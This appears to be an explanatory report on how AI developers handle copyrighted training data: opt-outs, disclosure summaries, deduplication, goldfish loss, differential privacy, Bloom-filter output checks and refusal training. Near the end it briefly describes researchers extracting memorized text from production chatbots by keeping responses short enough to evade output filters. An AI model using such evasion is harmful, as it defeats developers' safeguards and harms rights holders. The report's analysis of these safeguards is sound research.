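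The lyric guardrails are harder to date. Anthropic says it has long used them and later strengthened them, but PayAuthors' summary of that filing gives no dates. They must have existed by August 2024, when the publishers asked the court to make Anthropic maintain its "already-implemented guardrails". The lawsuit had begun ten months earlier, so it could have prompted some of the work. The agreement's effect is narrower and much better documented. It stops Anthropic from weakening the guardrails while the case continues.

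Lawsuits may often affect engineering by making an existing control harder to remove. A company might otherwise relax a filter that annoyed users or slowed down its product. Once a court order or an indemnity depends on the filter, an engineer who wants to change it has to ask a lawyer first.

None of the controls in the table changes the training procedure to reduce memorization. American law has so far given developers little reason to make that change, since Anthropic paid the *Bartz* settlement over how it got its books and the *Concord* agreement covers only Claude's inputs and outputs. The Munich lyrics judgment creates a more direct incentive because the court treated memorized text in the weights as an infringing copy, but OpenAI is still appealing it.

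## Where training data comes from and how it is recorded

A developer that wants to leave a work out of its training data has to find every copy of it. Even if a newspaper doesn't want AI companies to train on an investigation it published, the article could still reach a model, because each stage of preparing the data can fail differently.

### One article's route into a model

A developer can collect text with its own crawler, a program that follows links and saves web pages. OpenAI runs one named GPTBot, and Anthropic runs ClaudeBot. The developer can also download Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of billions of web pages, or buy text from a publisher or a data broker. It can buy printed books and scan them, as Anthropic did.

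Websites give each crawler separate instructions. If a newspaper blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl's crawler, OpenAI can still get its articles by downloading Common Crawl's data. A paywall may not prevent this either, because many sites send the whole article to the reader's browser and then hide it with a script. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that Common Crawl's software doesn't run such scripts, so it saves the full text.

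Next, the developer should check for opt-outs. A website's owner can ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to stay off the whole site by adding two lines to the robots.txt file, but a crawler can ignore the request. Even when a crawler complies, the opt-out doesn't affect copies collected earlier, such as those made before a newspaper blocked GPTBot in August 2023, the month OpenAI announced it. To honor the newspaper's wishes, a developer would have to apply current opt-outs to its old data as well.

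The developer can then apply a blocklist, which removes everything from certain web domains regardless of what their robots.txt files allow. It does not affect pages on other domains.

Licenses are harder to check automatically. The license statement at the bottom of a page may cover the site's design but not its articles. Someone may also have posted another person's work under a license they had no right to grant, and software that reads only the label will accept the work. The Common Pile paper, which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, calls this second problem "license laundering".

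At this point a careful developer would save a source record with the article's address, the date of collection, the opt-outs in force that day, any license and a digital fingerprint of the text. Developers can easily lose this information later, when they clean pages, split them up and merge them with other datasets that may contain only text. Without it, the developer may not know which files to remove if the newspaper objects two years later. The same record would help the developer trace poisoned data, which is text planted to change a model's behavior.

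Finally, the developer decides how much of each source to put in the training mix. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, according to its 2020 paper on the model. A model therefore trains on an article from a favored source more times and is more likely to memorize it.

### The copy on another site

The newspaper's copyright covers the article wherever it appears, but the opt-out applies only to the newspaper's own web addresses. A partner newspaper may have republished the article, or a reader may have pasted it into a forum, and those sites' own robots.txt files may allow all crawling. Web archives also hold copies, and publishers have begun to block AI access to the archives, as Euronews reported in *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* (2026).

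Deduplication doesn't reliably solve this, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. If the developer applies the blocklist first, it removes the newspaper's original, and the deduplication software then keeps the forum copy because it looks unique. If the developer removes duplicates first, the software keeps one of the two versions, and the blocklist catches the article only if that version is the newspaper's.

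A better method would compare the text itself. The newspaper could supply its articles, or fingerprints of them, and the developer could search all its data for matches. Exact fingerprints no longer match after a small edit, so the software would need to compare many short runs of words. It would still miss translations, and the developer would have to decide how much overlap counts as a match when another page quotes an article at length.

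OpenAI's statements in litigation suggest that a blocklist may not show that a publisher's work is absent from training data. According to PayAuthors' summary of OpenAI's October brief against the news publishers, OpenAI says it used Common Crawl data subject to Common Crawl's robots.txt policy, filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist and did not bypass paywalls. OpenAI also says the publishers' experts found millions of the publishers' works in its training data. Both statements can be true if OpenAI collected the articles before it adopted the blocklist, or got them from other sites or datasets.

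Song lyrics are an even harder case because so many sites carry them. Anthropic told the court in *Concord* that it had to gather essentially all the publicly available text on the internet and did not specifically seek out lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). This account is plausible, but it too comes from a litigant, and it helps Anthropic argue that reproducing lyrics was never the purpose of training. With collection that broad, blocking the main lyrics sites would probably have left many of the songs in the training data.

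### A shared opt-out signal

Publishers have also had to keep track of every new crawler's name. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a single signal against training. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a proposal by Anthropic employee Kevin Kelley, uses robots.txt rules but names a purpose where a crawler's name would normally go. A newspaper could use it to opt its articles out of training while leaving its press releases open.

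The signal governs how companies use a page, not whether their crawlers may fetch it, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. A publisher could therefore refuse training without disappearing from search results. The companies will not all apply the signal in the same way. Google will also apply it to "grounding", in which the Gemini chatbot uses web pages to support its answers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on March 1, 2027, so sites that rely on them will need to switch.

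The proposal is still one person's draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, began working on such preferences itself almost two years ago. Alissa Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, argues that the announcements and much of the press coverage left out this context. Technology companies would rather settle the matter at the task force than through the EU. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, an article on an industry-backed policy site, urges the European Commission to support international standards and not to mandate opt-out tools that Wham considers ineffective.

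A common signal would make compliance easier for both sides and weaken the excuse that publishers' wishes are unclear. But it would still apply only to a web address, so it wouldn't cover the copy on the forum.

### What licenses buy

A license can settle whether training is permitted if the seller controls the rights. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors a three-year AI training license for $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher. The terms reportedly limited the model's output to 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book. Plaintiffs have sought similar limits in court. The price per book was in the same range as the *Bartz* settlement's roughly $3,000 per work.

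News deals often cover more than training. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes partnerships that may include the right to display articles in OpenAI's products or access to private archives. OpenAI says there that it doesn't pursue partnerships solely to get publicly available data. Its lawyer Mark Gray cited the company's contract with the Associated Press when he argued against a disclosure requirement before California lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

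A deal with a publisher doesn't prove that OpenAI licensed all of that publisher's text in its training data. The company seems to pay for what it can't collect from the open web and rely on fair use or the EU's text and data mining exception for much of the rest.

### What the disclosure laws require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and the requirement applies to open-source models. The required sections generally don't cover pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering a question.

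The amount of detail depends on the source:

- For total size, a developer picks one of three ranges. The top range for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens.
- It must name each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- For data from its own crawlers, it must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer.
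- For licensed data, it only has to answer yes or no and give the type of content.

Developers do not have to list individual works or reveal their training mix. The Commission says these limits protect trade secrets. It recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. Open Future, which had proposed its own template, criticizes the Commission in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for replacing precise figures with broad ranges.

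California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires less. Developers must publish a "high-level" summary of their training data, including its sources, its volume, when it was collected and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. Mondaq reports that the law also sets no specific penalty, and that xAI sued to block it shortly before it took effect.

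OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. OpenAI discloses that it uses trillions of tokens, that some of the data may be under copyright and that it began collecting around 2018, but it doesn't name any datasets. One stated aim of the law was to let consumers compare competing systems, as Jones Day noted in *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). Because the summary doesn't describe each system separately, consumers can't use it to compare even OpenAI's own models.

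A second California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in a June 2026 Techdirt article that compliance would be practically impossible, noting that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to check against. The lack of a list is a serious problem for web text, but a much weaker objection for books that a company bought and scanned, because the company could have recorded the titles.

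### Two published summaries

OpenAI published its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 dates from July. Both companies filled in the same form:

| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
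| Commercial licenses | "Other", with a note on partnerships | Yes, with no names |
| Crawler and period | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Most-crawled domains | Kinds of site only | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com and .org |
| Other sources | Data made by OpenAI and its vendors | "Acquired physical texts" |

A newspaper can check Common Crawl's public index to see whether its pages are included. OpenAI writes that it also tries to apply GPTBot opt-outs to public datasets, where such signals exist for the domains in them. This would remove the pages of a publisher that blocked GPTBot but not Common Crawl. It would not remove copies of the publisher's articles on other domains, and the publisher can't check whether OpenAI's filter worked.

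A novelist learns less from Anthropic's description of its training data. "Acquired physical texts" presumably refers to books like those Anthropic bought and scanned, but the company doesn't give their titles or say how many there are. It also promises to respect robots.txt "where appropriate" without explaining when it considers doing so inappropriate.

Some entries may also be inaccurate. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so GPTBot can't have been collecting pages for it in March 2013. The date may describe the age of the oldest data, but it conflicts with the 2018 starting date on the company's California page. OpenAI also says it used public image datasets but names none. Under the 3% rule, all of them could be small enough to leave out only if there were at least 34. It may have used that many, or the list may be incomplete.

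Neither company lists the domain names. Their best defense is that the Commission's notice describes this item as a summary in "narrative form", but the form itself clearly calls for a list and gives "example.com" as a sample entry.

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla have built a system of 242 checks for grading public summaries of training content. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by January 12, 2026 and found five, none from a major provider. Most of the large companies published theirs much later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before EU enforcement began.

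The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, plus 46 models that appear to need one. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+. Several small open projects get an A or A+ on both, so the template does allow a useful answer. The grades assess only the documents, so a developer could in principle earn an A+ for clearly describing data it had no right to use.

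The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The tracker, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating the public summaries in particular.

### Models built on permitted text

Developers could avoid much of this uncertainty by training only on text they clearly have permission to use. In June 2025, a group including the nonprofit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, a dataset of openly licensed and public domain text. It contains eight terabytes from 30 sources, such as research papers, old books, government documents and code. The group used it to train two models with seven billion weights each, one with one trillion tokens and the other with two trillion.

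The researchers compared the first Common Pile model with Meta's original Llama 7B, which is about the same size and had about the same amount of training. The Common Pile model averaged 54.7 over eleven tests, and Llama averaged 53.4. The Common Pile model did much better on programming and on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (42.4 against 34.8), but much worse on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene (62.6 against 76.2). Openly licensed collections probably contain too little casual writing about ordinary life.

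At that scale, training only on permitted text reduced performance slightly on average, and the effect varied by task. Llama 7B is from early 2023, though, and the leading models now train on far more text than the Common Pile contains. A developer could repeat the permitted text many times, but that would increase memorization. Memorizing permitted text would raise fewer copyright problems, although many open licenses still require credit to the author.

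Apertus, which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released in September 2025, was trained under a looser rule. Its developers used public web text without asking each author, but removed sites that had opted out. They applied the sites' robots.txt files from January 2025 to crawls going back years, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The remaining text was enough to train on 15 trillion tokens. They also changed the training loss to reduce memorization.

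The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus averaged 67.5 on a set of general language tests, against 67.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, but was clearly behind on MMLU. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the opt-outs. In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus, ran a more controlled test by training small models with and without the opted-out sites. They found almost no loss of general knowledge, but excluding major publishers reduced performance in specialized areas such as biomedicine.

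These results weaken the claim that a useful model needs every page on the web. They don't show that a leading model could also do without some pages, because nobody has published the same comparison at that scale. The loss in performance could also grow as more sites opt out, particularly if those sites have the best text on a subject.

Newer projects try to get more training data from fewer sources. The French company Pleias trained Baguettotron, a model with only 321 million weights, on synthetic text generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The summary of its training data has the tracker's top grade. Synthetic text makes sources harder to record, however, because the model that generated it had its own training data. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 and two earlier models as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, so a full account of Astra's data would have to include the data used to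 train those three models.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Outsiders can search open training data instead of relying on a summary of it. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released a tool called OLMoTrace for its OLMo models. The tool finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, usually within about five seconds.

The data contains 4.6 trillion tokens, too many to read through for each answer, so the developers built an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. The software can look up a phrase in this index much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matches, keeps those with the least common words and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance to the whole answer.

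OLMoTrace could find the newspaper's article on the forum because it searches by wording rather than by web address, but it would miss a paraphrase. A match identifies a possible source but doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from that document, since the same sentence may appear in hundreds of others, or the model may have produced a common phrase on its own.

The tool needs the full training text, so nobody outside OpenAI could build one for GPT-6 Astra from the two lines about Common Crawl in its summary. The publishers suing OpenAI could search the data used to train its earlier models only because a court gave them access.

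## Training methods that reduce memorization

Blocklists and opt-outs miss copies, so a developer will probably train on some protected text by accident. Three methods can still make the model less likely to memorize the wording, and unlike an output filter, they affect the weights. Deduplication removes repeated copies before training. Goldfish loss excludes some tokens in every passage from what the model learns to predict. Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of text can change the weights.

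### Deduplication

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, tested two techniques that developers still use. In the first, software finds exact matches by building a sorted index like OLMoTrace's, which puts repeated passages next to each other. When two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the software deletes the run from one of them.

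The second technique, MinHash, looks for nearly identical documents. It breaks each document into overlapping five-word runs and uses a compact signature to estimate how many of those runs two documents share. A slower comparison then checks the likely matches.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" reports that one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appears 61,036 times in C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. The paper compares models with 1.5 billion weights trained on the original and deduplicated data, each of which generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. With the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens belonged to runs of 50 tokens or more copied from the training data. Removing exact repeated passages reduced this to 0.14%, and removing near-duplicate documents with MinHash reduced it to 0.19%. Deduplication was inexpensive because the software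 runs on ordinary processors and a smaller dataset takes less computation to train on. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the model trained on the original.

Deduplication reduces memorization less when someone tries to extract the text. Carlini and colleagues tested the same models in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). Among sequences that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, the model trained after exact deduplication had memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original data.

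Copying persists partly because of quotations. A 30-word quotation is usually too short for the exact method to catch. MinHash misses even long quotations, because two book reviews that quote the same paragraph of a novel have little else in common. Several recent pipelines compare only whole documents, so they could let the same famous paragraph through thousands of times. One is described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and its developers accept some wrongful deletions in exchange for speed and catching more duplicates.

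Light editing can defeat both techniques. If an editor changes every twentieth word of an article, no unchanged run is long enough for the exact method to detect. Each changed word also breaks five of the five-word runs, so the two versions share only 60% of their combined runs. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, MinHash would flag such a pair less than 2% of the time. Yet *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, according to a summary in *Merlin* (2026).

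Some memorization doesn't depend on repetition. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "recitation" of frequently repeated text from "recollection" of text that a model rarely saw in training. Recitation is more common, but deduplication cannot prevent recollection.

Developers also deliberately repeat some text after removing duplicates. The report on the open model *K2-V2* (2025) describes control over later repetition as the most important benefit of removing near-duplicates. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web dataset used to train Apertus, calls a similar step "rehydration". *Memorization Sinks* (2025) found that small models trained with some repetition predicted new text better than models trained on deduplicated data. Removing 61,000 copies of an advertisement does no harm, but a developer may want to train several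 times on good books and journalism, whose copyright owners are also more likely to sue.

### Goldfish loss

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make every token of a passage more likely. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed skipping some of them. A loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and theirs is

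L(θ) = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and θ is the model's weights. Gᵢ is 1 if the loss includes that token and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens included. If every Gᵢ is 1, this is the ordinary loss. The model still reads an omitted token as context for later tokens, but it isn't trained to predict it.

If the software omits one token in four, a 50-token passage has about 12 gaps. If the model has memorized everything else and guesses each gap correctly half the time, its chance of reproducing the passage exactly is 0.5¹², or about 0.024%. If the text is predictable enough that the model guesses correctly nine times in ten, the chance rises to 28%. The method therefore protects formulaic text much less well than original prose.

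The software has to omit the same tokens every time a passage recurs, whichever website it appears on. If it chose them at random, the chance that it would omit a particular token from all of ten copies would be about one in a million, so the model would soon have trained on the whole passage. Hans and colleagues instead used a hash, a function that turns the preceding 13 tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for those tokens. If the number falls below a cutoff, the software omits the next token. Hashing far fewer tokens would interfere with learning common phrases. With seven tokens, a model might never learn that "Power" follows "the Los Angeles Department of Water and".

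To test goldfish loss under extreme conditions, the researchers trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating each article 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training and none with goldfish loss. They also trained a smaller model on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. When one token in three or four was left out of the loss calculation, the model reproduced little more of those passages than a model that had never seen them.

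Omitting tokens slows learning. With one token in four omitted, the model needed 26.7 billion tokens of input to match ordinary training on 20 billion. Processing a third more data would be a serious expense for a frontier model.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used a much milder setting, omitting only 2% of tokens and hashing the preceding 50 tokens instead of 13. The best evidence for this setting comes from *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), which compared models trained with and without it. The researchers gave each model a short prompt from a book and scored how much of the next 500 tokens it reproduced in the right order, with 1 meaning all of them. After 128 exposures to the text, an ordinary model with eight billion weights scored above 0.95 on most passages. Goldfish models stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as ordinary ones on general tests.

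Hernández-Cano and colleagues then ran a similar test on the full Apertus models, after planting Project Gutenberg texts in the training data up to 128 times. Both models scored about 0.18, no higher than on Gutenberg texts they had not planted. For the 70-billion-weight model, the longest unbroken match averaged only about six tokens. This is better than expected, since a 50-token passage has only one gap on average at this setting. It may be partly because 128 copies are very few among 15 trillion tokens. The test had no ordinary 70-billion-weight model for comparison, so it can't separate that effect from goldfish loss.

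Of 10,672 test passages, the Apertus models reproduced 22 with a score of at least 0.7. All 22 came from canonical works that also appear many times on the web, including Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web copies had different line breaks, or the software had split their words into different tokens. The software used a hash of the preceding tokens to choose which tokens to omit, so one changed token could alter the choices for the next 50 positions. The model could then learn from one copy what the software had omitted from another. These works are out of copyright, but hit songs have the same problem because lyrics sites format the same words in many ways.

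Goldfish loss also does not guarantee protection against memorization. The model may still have memorized all the text between the omitted tokens, and someone with the weights can search for likely words to fill the gaps. Hans and colleagues found that a model trained with one token in three omitted resisted such a search, but that the search recovered more text when fewer tokens were omitted. The published Apertus tests used two ordinary ways of generating text rather than a search. A court that asks what the weights contain, as the Munich judges did, might not accept that a few missing words make a difference.

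The method also cannot undo earlier memorization. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers applied it while further training existing models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Exact copying fell to about the level for text outside the experiment, but rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had already learned the omitted tokens from Wikipedia.

In October 2026, Xu, Turki and colleagues reported in *Apertus 1.5* that they had kept the same settings and extended the method to images and audio. Their evaluations, unlike those in the first report, have no section on memorization.

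### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. Roughly, training should produce nearly the same range of models whether or not any one record was in the data. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

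Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. To meet the definition, the training software calculates how each record would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total.

Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most about one in nine billion, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If training without a certain passage had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a model that recites it, including the passage in one training sequence could raise that chance to at most about 7.5 in a billion.

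When ten sequences contain copies of a text, the factor e^ε is raised to the tenth power. It becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the limit on the same chance rises to nearly one in two. With thousands of copies, the guarantee no longer sets a useful limit. The real chance may be far lower, but a developer could no longer prove it. VaultGemma's guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, and Google's data mix could include the same document up to seven times.

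This is a poor match for copyright, where the disputed works are often the most widely copied ones. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that differential privacy can protect users who do nothing to induce copying, but only if no protected expression appears in more than one training item. Under that condition, the chance of copying is at most roughly

e^ε × β × N

where β is the chance that the user would have copied a work without access to it, and N is the number of copyrighted works that the dataset gives access to. A single quotation in a review breaks the condition, so a developer would first need the perfect deduplication that no existing method provides.

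In practice, VaultGemma did better than its guarantee requires. Google prompted it with about a million samples from the training data and found no memorization, even when counting near-exact matches. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some text. The protection also covers the weights, so it holds even if anyone can download the model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* considers protecting the weights a mismatch for chatbots, which expose only their outputs, but a developer would want that protection if a court treated the weights as a copy.

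The cost in performance is large:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. Google says VaultGemma is roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma's batch size and number of training steps imply that this small model processed about 53 trillion tokens, including repeats, more than three times as many as the first Apertus models.

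Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3. They asked models to write Wikipedia-style articles from a title and used software to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the software found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which came out before any of those articles existed.

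The researchers also trained GPT-2 on invented facts with different amounts of noise. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times per pass. VaultGemma answers some trivia questions at an ε of 2, so these thresholds don't carry over directly to large training runs. But they illustrate the basic difficulty that the method limits the learning of rare facts for the same reason it limits the memorization of rare sentences.

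A developer can reduce the drawbacks of differential privacy by using it only in fine-tuning, as *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does for a coding model. This protects the fine-tuning data but doesn't remove anything the model memorized in pretraining.

### What frontier developers have disclosed

Deduplication is the only one of these methods that frontier developers clearly use routinely. OpenAI has used it since at least GPT-3, and *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* also lists Gopher, an early DeepMind model, among those trained on data without near-duplicates. It is much harder to find out how often companies then repeat the remaining text, because the public summaries that the EU requires don't have to reveal the training mix.

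Google released VaultGemma to encourage research, and did not say in its report whether any Gemini model uses differential privacy. A leading model seems unlikely to use it, given the loss of performance. The large-scale evidence on goldfish loss comes from Apertus, a public research project, and it is unclear whether any frontier developer has adopted the method.

Google's report also shows that memorization has fallen from one ordinary Gemma release to the next. Google attributes the decline to changes in "the training architecture and recipe" but doesn't identify them. In Meta's Llama models, memorization has generally risen with each release. Outsiders could measure both trends because the weights are public, but they can't tell which training decisions caused them.

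## Filters and refusals that block copied output

Even if a model has memorized a text, its developer can try to keep the text from reaching users. A commercial chatbot can have up to four layers of protection between a request and the finished answer.

In refusal training, the developer gives the model requests for protected text during fine-tuning and rewards it for declining or offering a summary instead. In its motion against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) says it trains its models to recognize and refuse such requests, and that it kept improving the method through 2023 and 2024. It describes the training as "enormously successful" in internal tests but gives no success rate.

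A trained refusal can respond to the meaning of a request, so rewording the request does not necessarily defeat it. But the model has to identify which texts are protected. OpenAI says that pretraining gives a model no way to distinguish a much-quoted copyrighted passage from an idiom or a public-domain speech, because all three recur often. Fine-tuning has to teach the difference by example, and the model can still reproduce protected text or refuse to quote text that is free to use.

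System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation, such as a rule against quoting more than a line of any song. A developer can change them in minutes without retraining the model, but the model does not always follow them. Businesses that build products on a model usually write their own instructions.

The other two layers are software outside the model. A matching filter compares each new piece of text with an index of protected works as the model generates it. A final check examines the finished response, so it can be slower and more thorough. Many chatbots display their answers as they generate them, though, so a user may read a copied passage before the final check is complete.

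*Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024), a study of news articles, had to exclude some articles because GPT and Claude models refused the request or an output filter blocked the answer. Despite such safeguards, Ahmed and colleagues extracted long passages from production models, partly by keeping each response short enough to avoid the filters.

In the news publishers' case, OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly selected articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the models had probably memorized very few of those articles. Two-thirds of the *Times* works in the case date from before 1981, according to PPC Land. A better test would use passages that a model is known to have memorized and compare its outputs with the safeguards on and off.

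### How a matching filter works

A basic matching filter works in four steps:

1. The developer cuts each protected work into overlapping sequences, such as tokens 1 to 10, 2 to 11 and 3 to 12.
2. The software stores these sequences in an index.
3. Whenever the model proposes a new token, the software looks up the sequence that would end with it.
4. If the sequence is in the index, the software ends the response or makes the model choose a different token.

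*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter of this kind called MemFree, which replaces the token that would complete a copied sequence. Rejecting the whole response and generating another fails when the model gives a memorized passage such a high probability that it produces the same passage every time.

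The lookup has to be very fast, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a sequence, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a new sequence, it runs the same functions and looks at the bits in the positions they give. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is definitely not in the index, so the filter never misses a sequence it holds. If they are all 1, the sequence is probably in the index, but other sequences may have set those bits by coincidence, so the filter can raise false alarms.

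Suppose a developer wanted to index all 10.8 million works in the news publishers' case, and that they average 1,100 tokens each. A new sequence starts at almost every token, which gives about 12 billion sequences. The space a Bloom filter needs for each one depends on the false-positive rate, f:

bits per sequence = −ln(f) / (ln 2)²

For a rate of one in a million, this is about 28.8 bits, or about 43 gigabytes for the whole index, which would fit in a single server's memory. Storing the ten-token sequences themselves would take roughly ten times as much space.

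The false-positive rate applies to each lookup, and an answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 lookups. A filter that acted on any single match would wrongly interrupt about one such answer in a thousand. The developer could avoid nearly all these errors by requiring several matches in a row. The filter would still catch a copied run of 50 tokens, because it contains 41 ten-token sequences.

Ippolito and colleagues saved more space by indexing only sequences that appeared more than once in the training data, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text. For the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, this reduced their filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. The smaller filter misses any passage that a model memorized from a single copy.

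### OpenAI's filter

OpenAI also uses a Bloom filter, which it calls a "fail-safe" behind its other measures. It says that checking every output against all its training data is infeasible, so it indexed only sequences that internal tests had found more likely to be regurgitated. This objection is reasonable for the training data as a whole, since indexing 10 trillion tokens would take about 36 terabytes by the same formula. It is much less persuasive for the works of the publishers who have sued, which would need only the 43 gigabytes.

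A partial index can catch only the passages the developer anticipated in its tests. OpenAI says the book authors' expert got one of its models to produce 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, after more than 5.3 million prompts across all the books. A working filter with that passage in its index should have stopped the output much earlier. Either the passage was missing from the index or the filter was not active for the model version the expert used.

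In a partly redacted motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) say that the filter came out of an effort called Project Giraffe, which began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They allege that OpenAI "pruned" datasets by keeping the *Times* content that was likely to be regurgitated and removing the rest. This may simply describe how OpenAI chose sequences for the filter's index.

If the publishers have the date right, OpenAI was working on the problem before any of these lawsuits. But the filter probably came after ChatGPT's release. The publishers say OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations by June 2023. If these are among the 88 million logs that predate the filter, ChatGPT ran without it for at least some of its first months.

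### Copilot and Gemini

According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the original version of its filter blocked Copilot suggestions that matched at least 150 characters of public code, or a few lines, ignoring spaces and line breaks. The following year, GitHub (2023) added an option to show a matching suggestion with a list of the repositories, or code collections, where it appears and their licenses. For open-source code, this can be more useful than blocking because the programmer can often use the code legally by giving credit and including the license.

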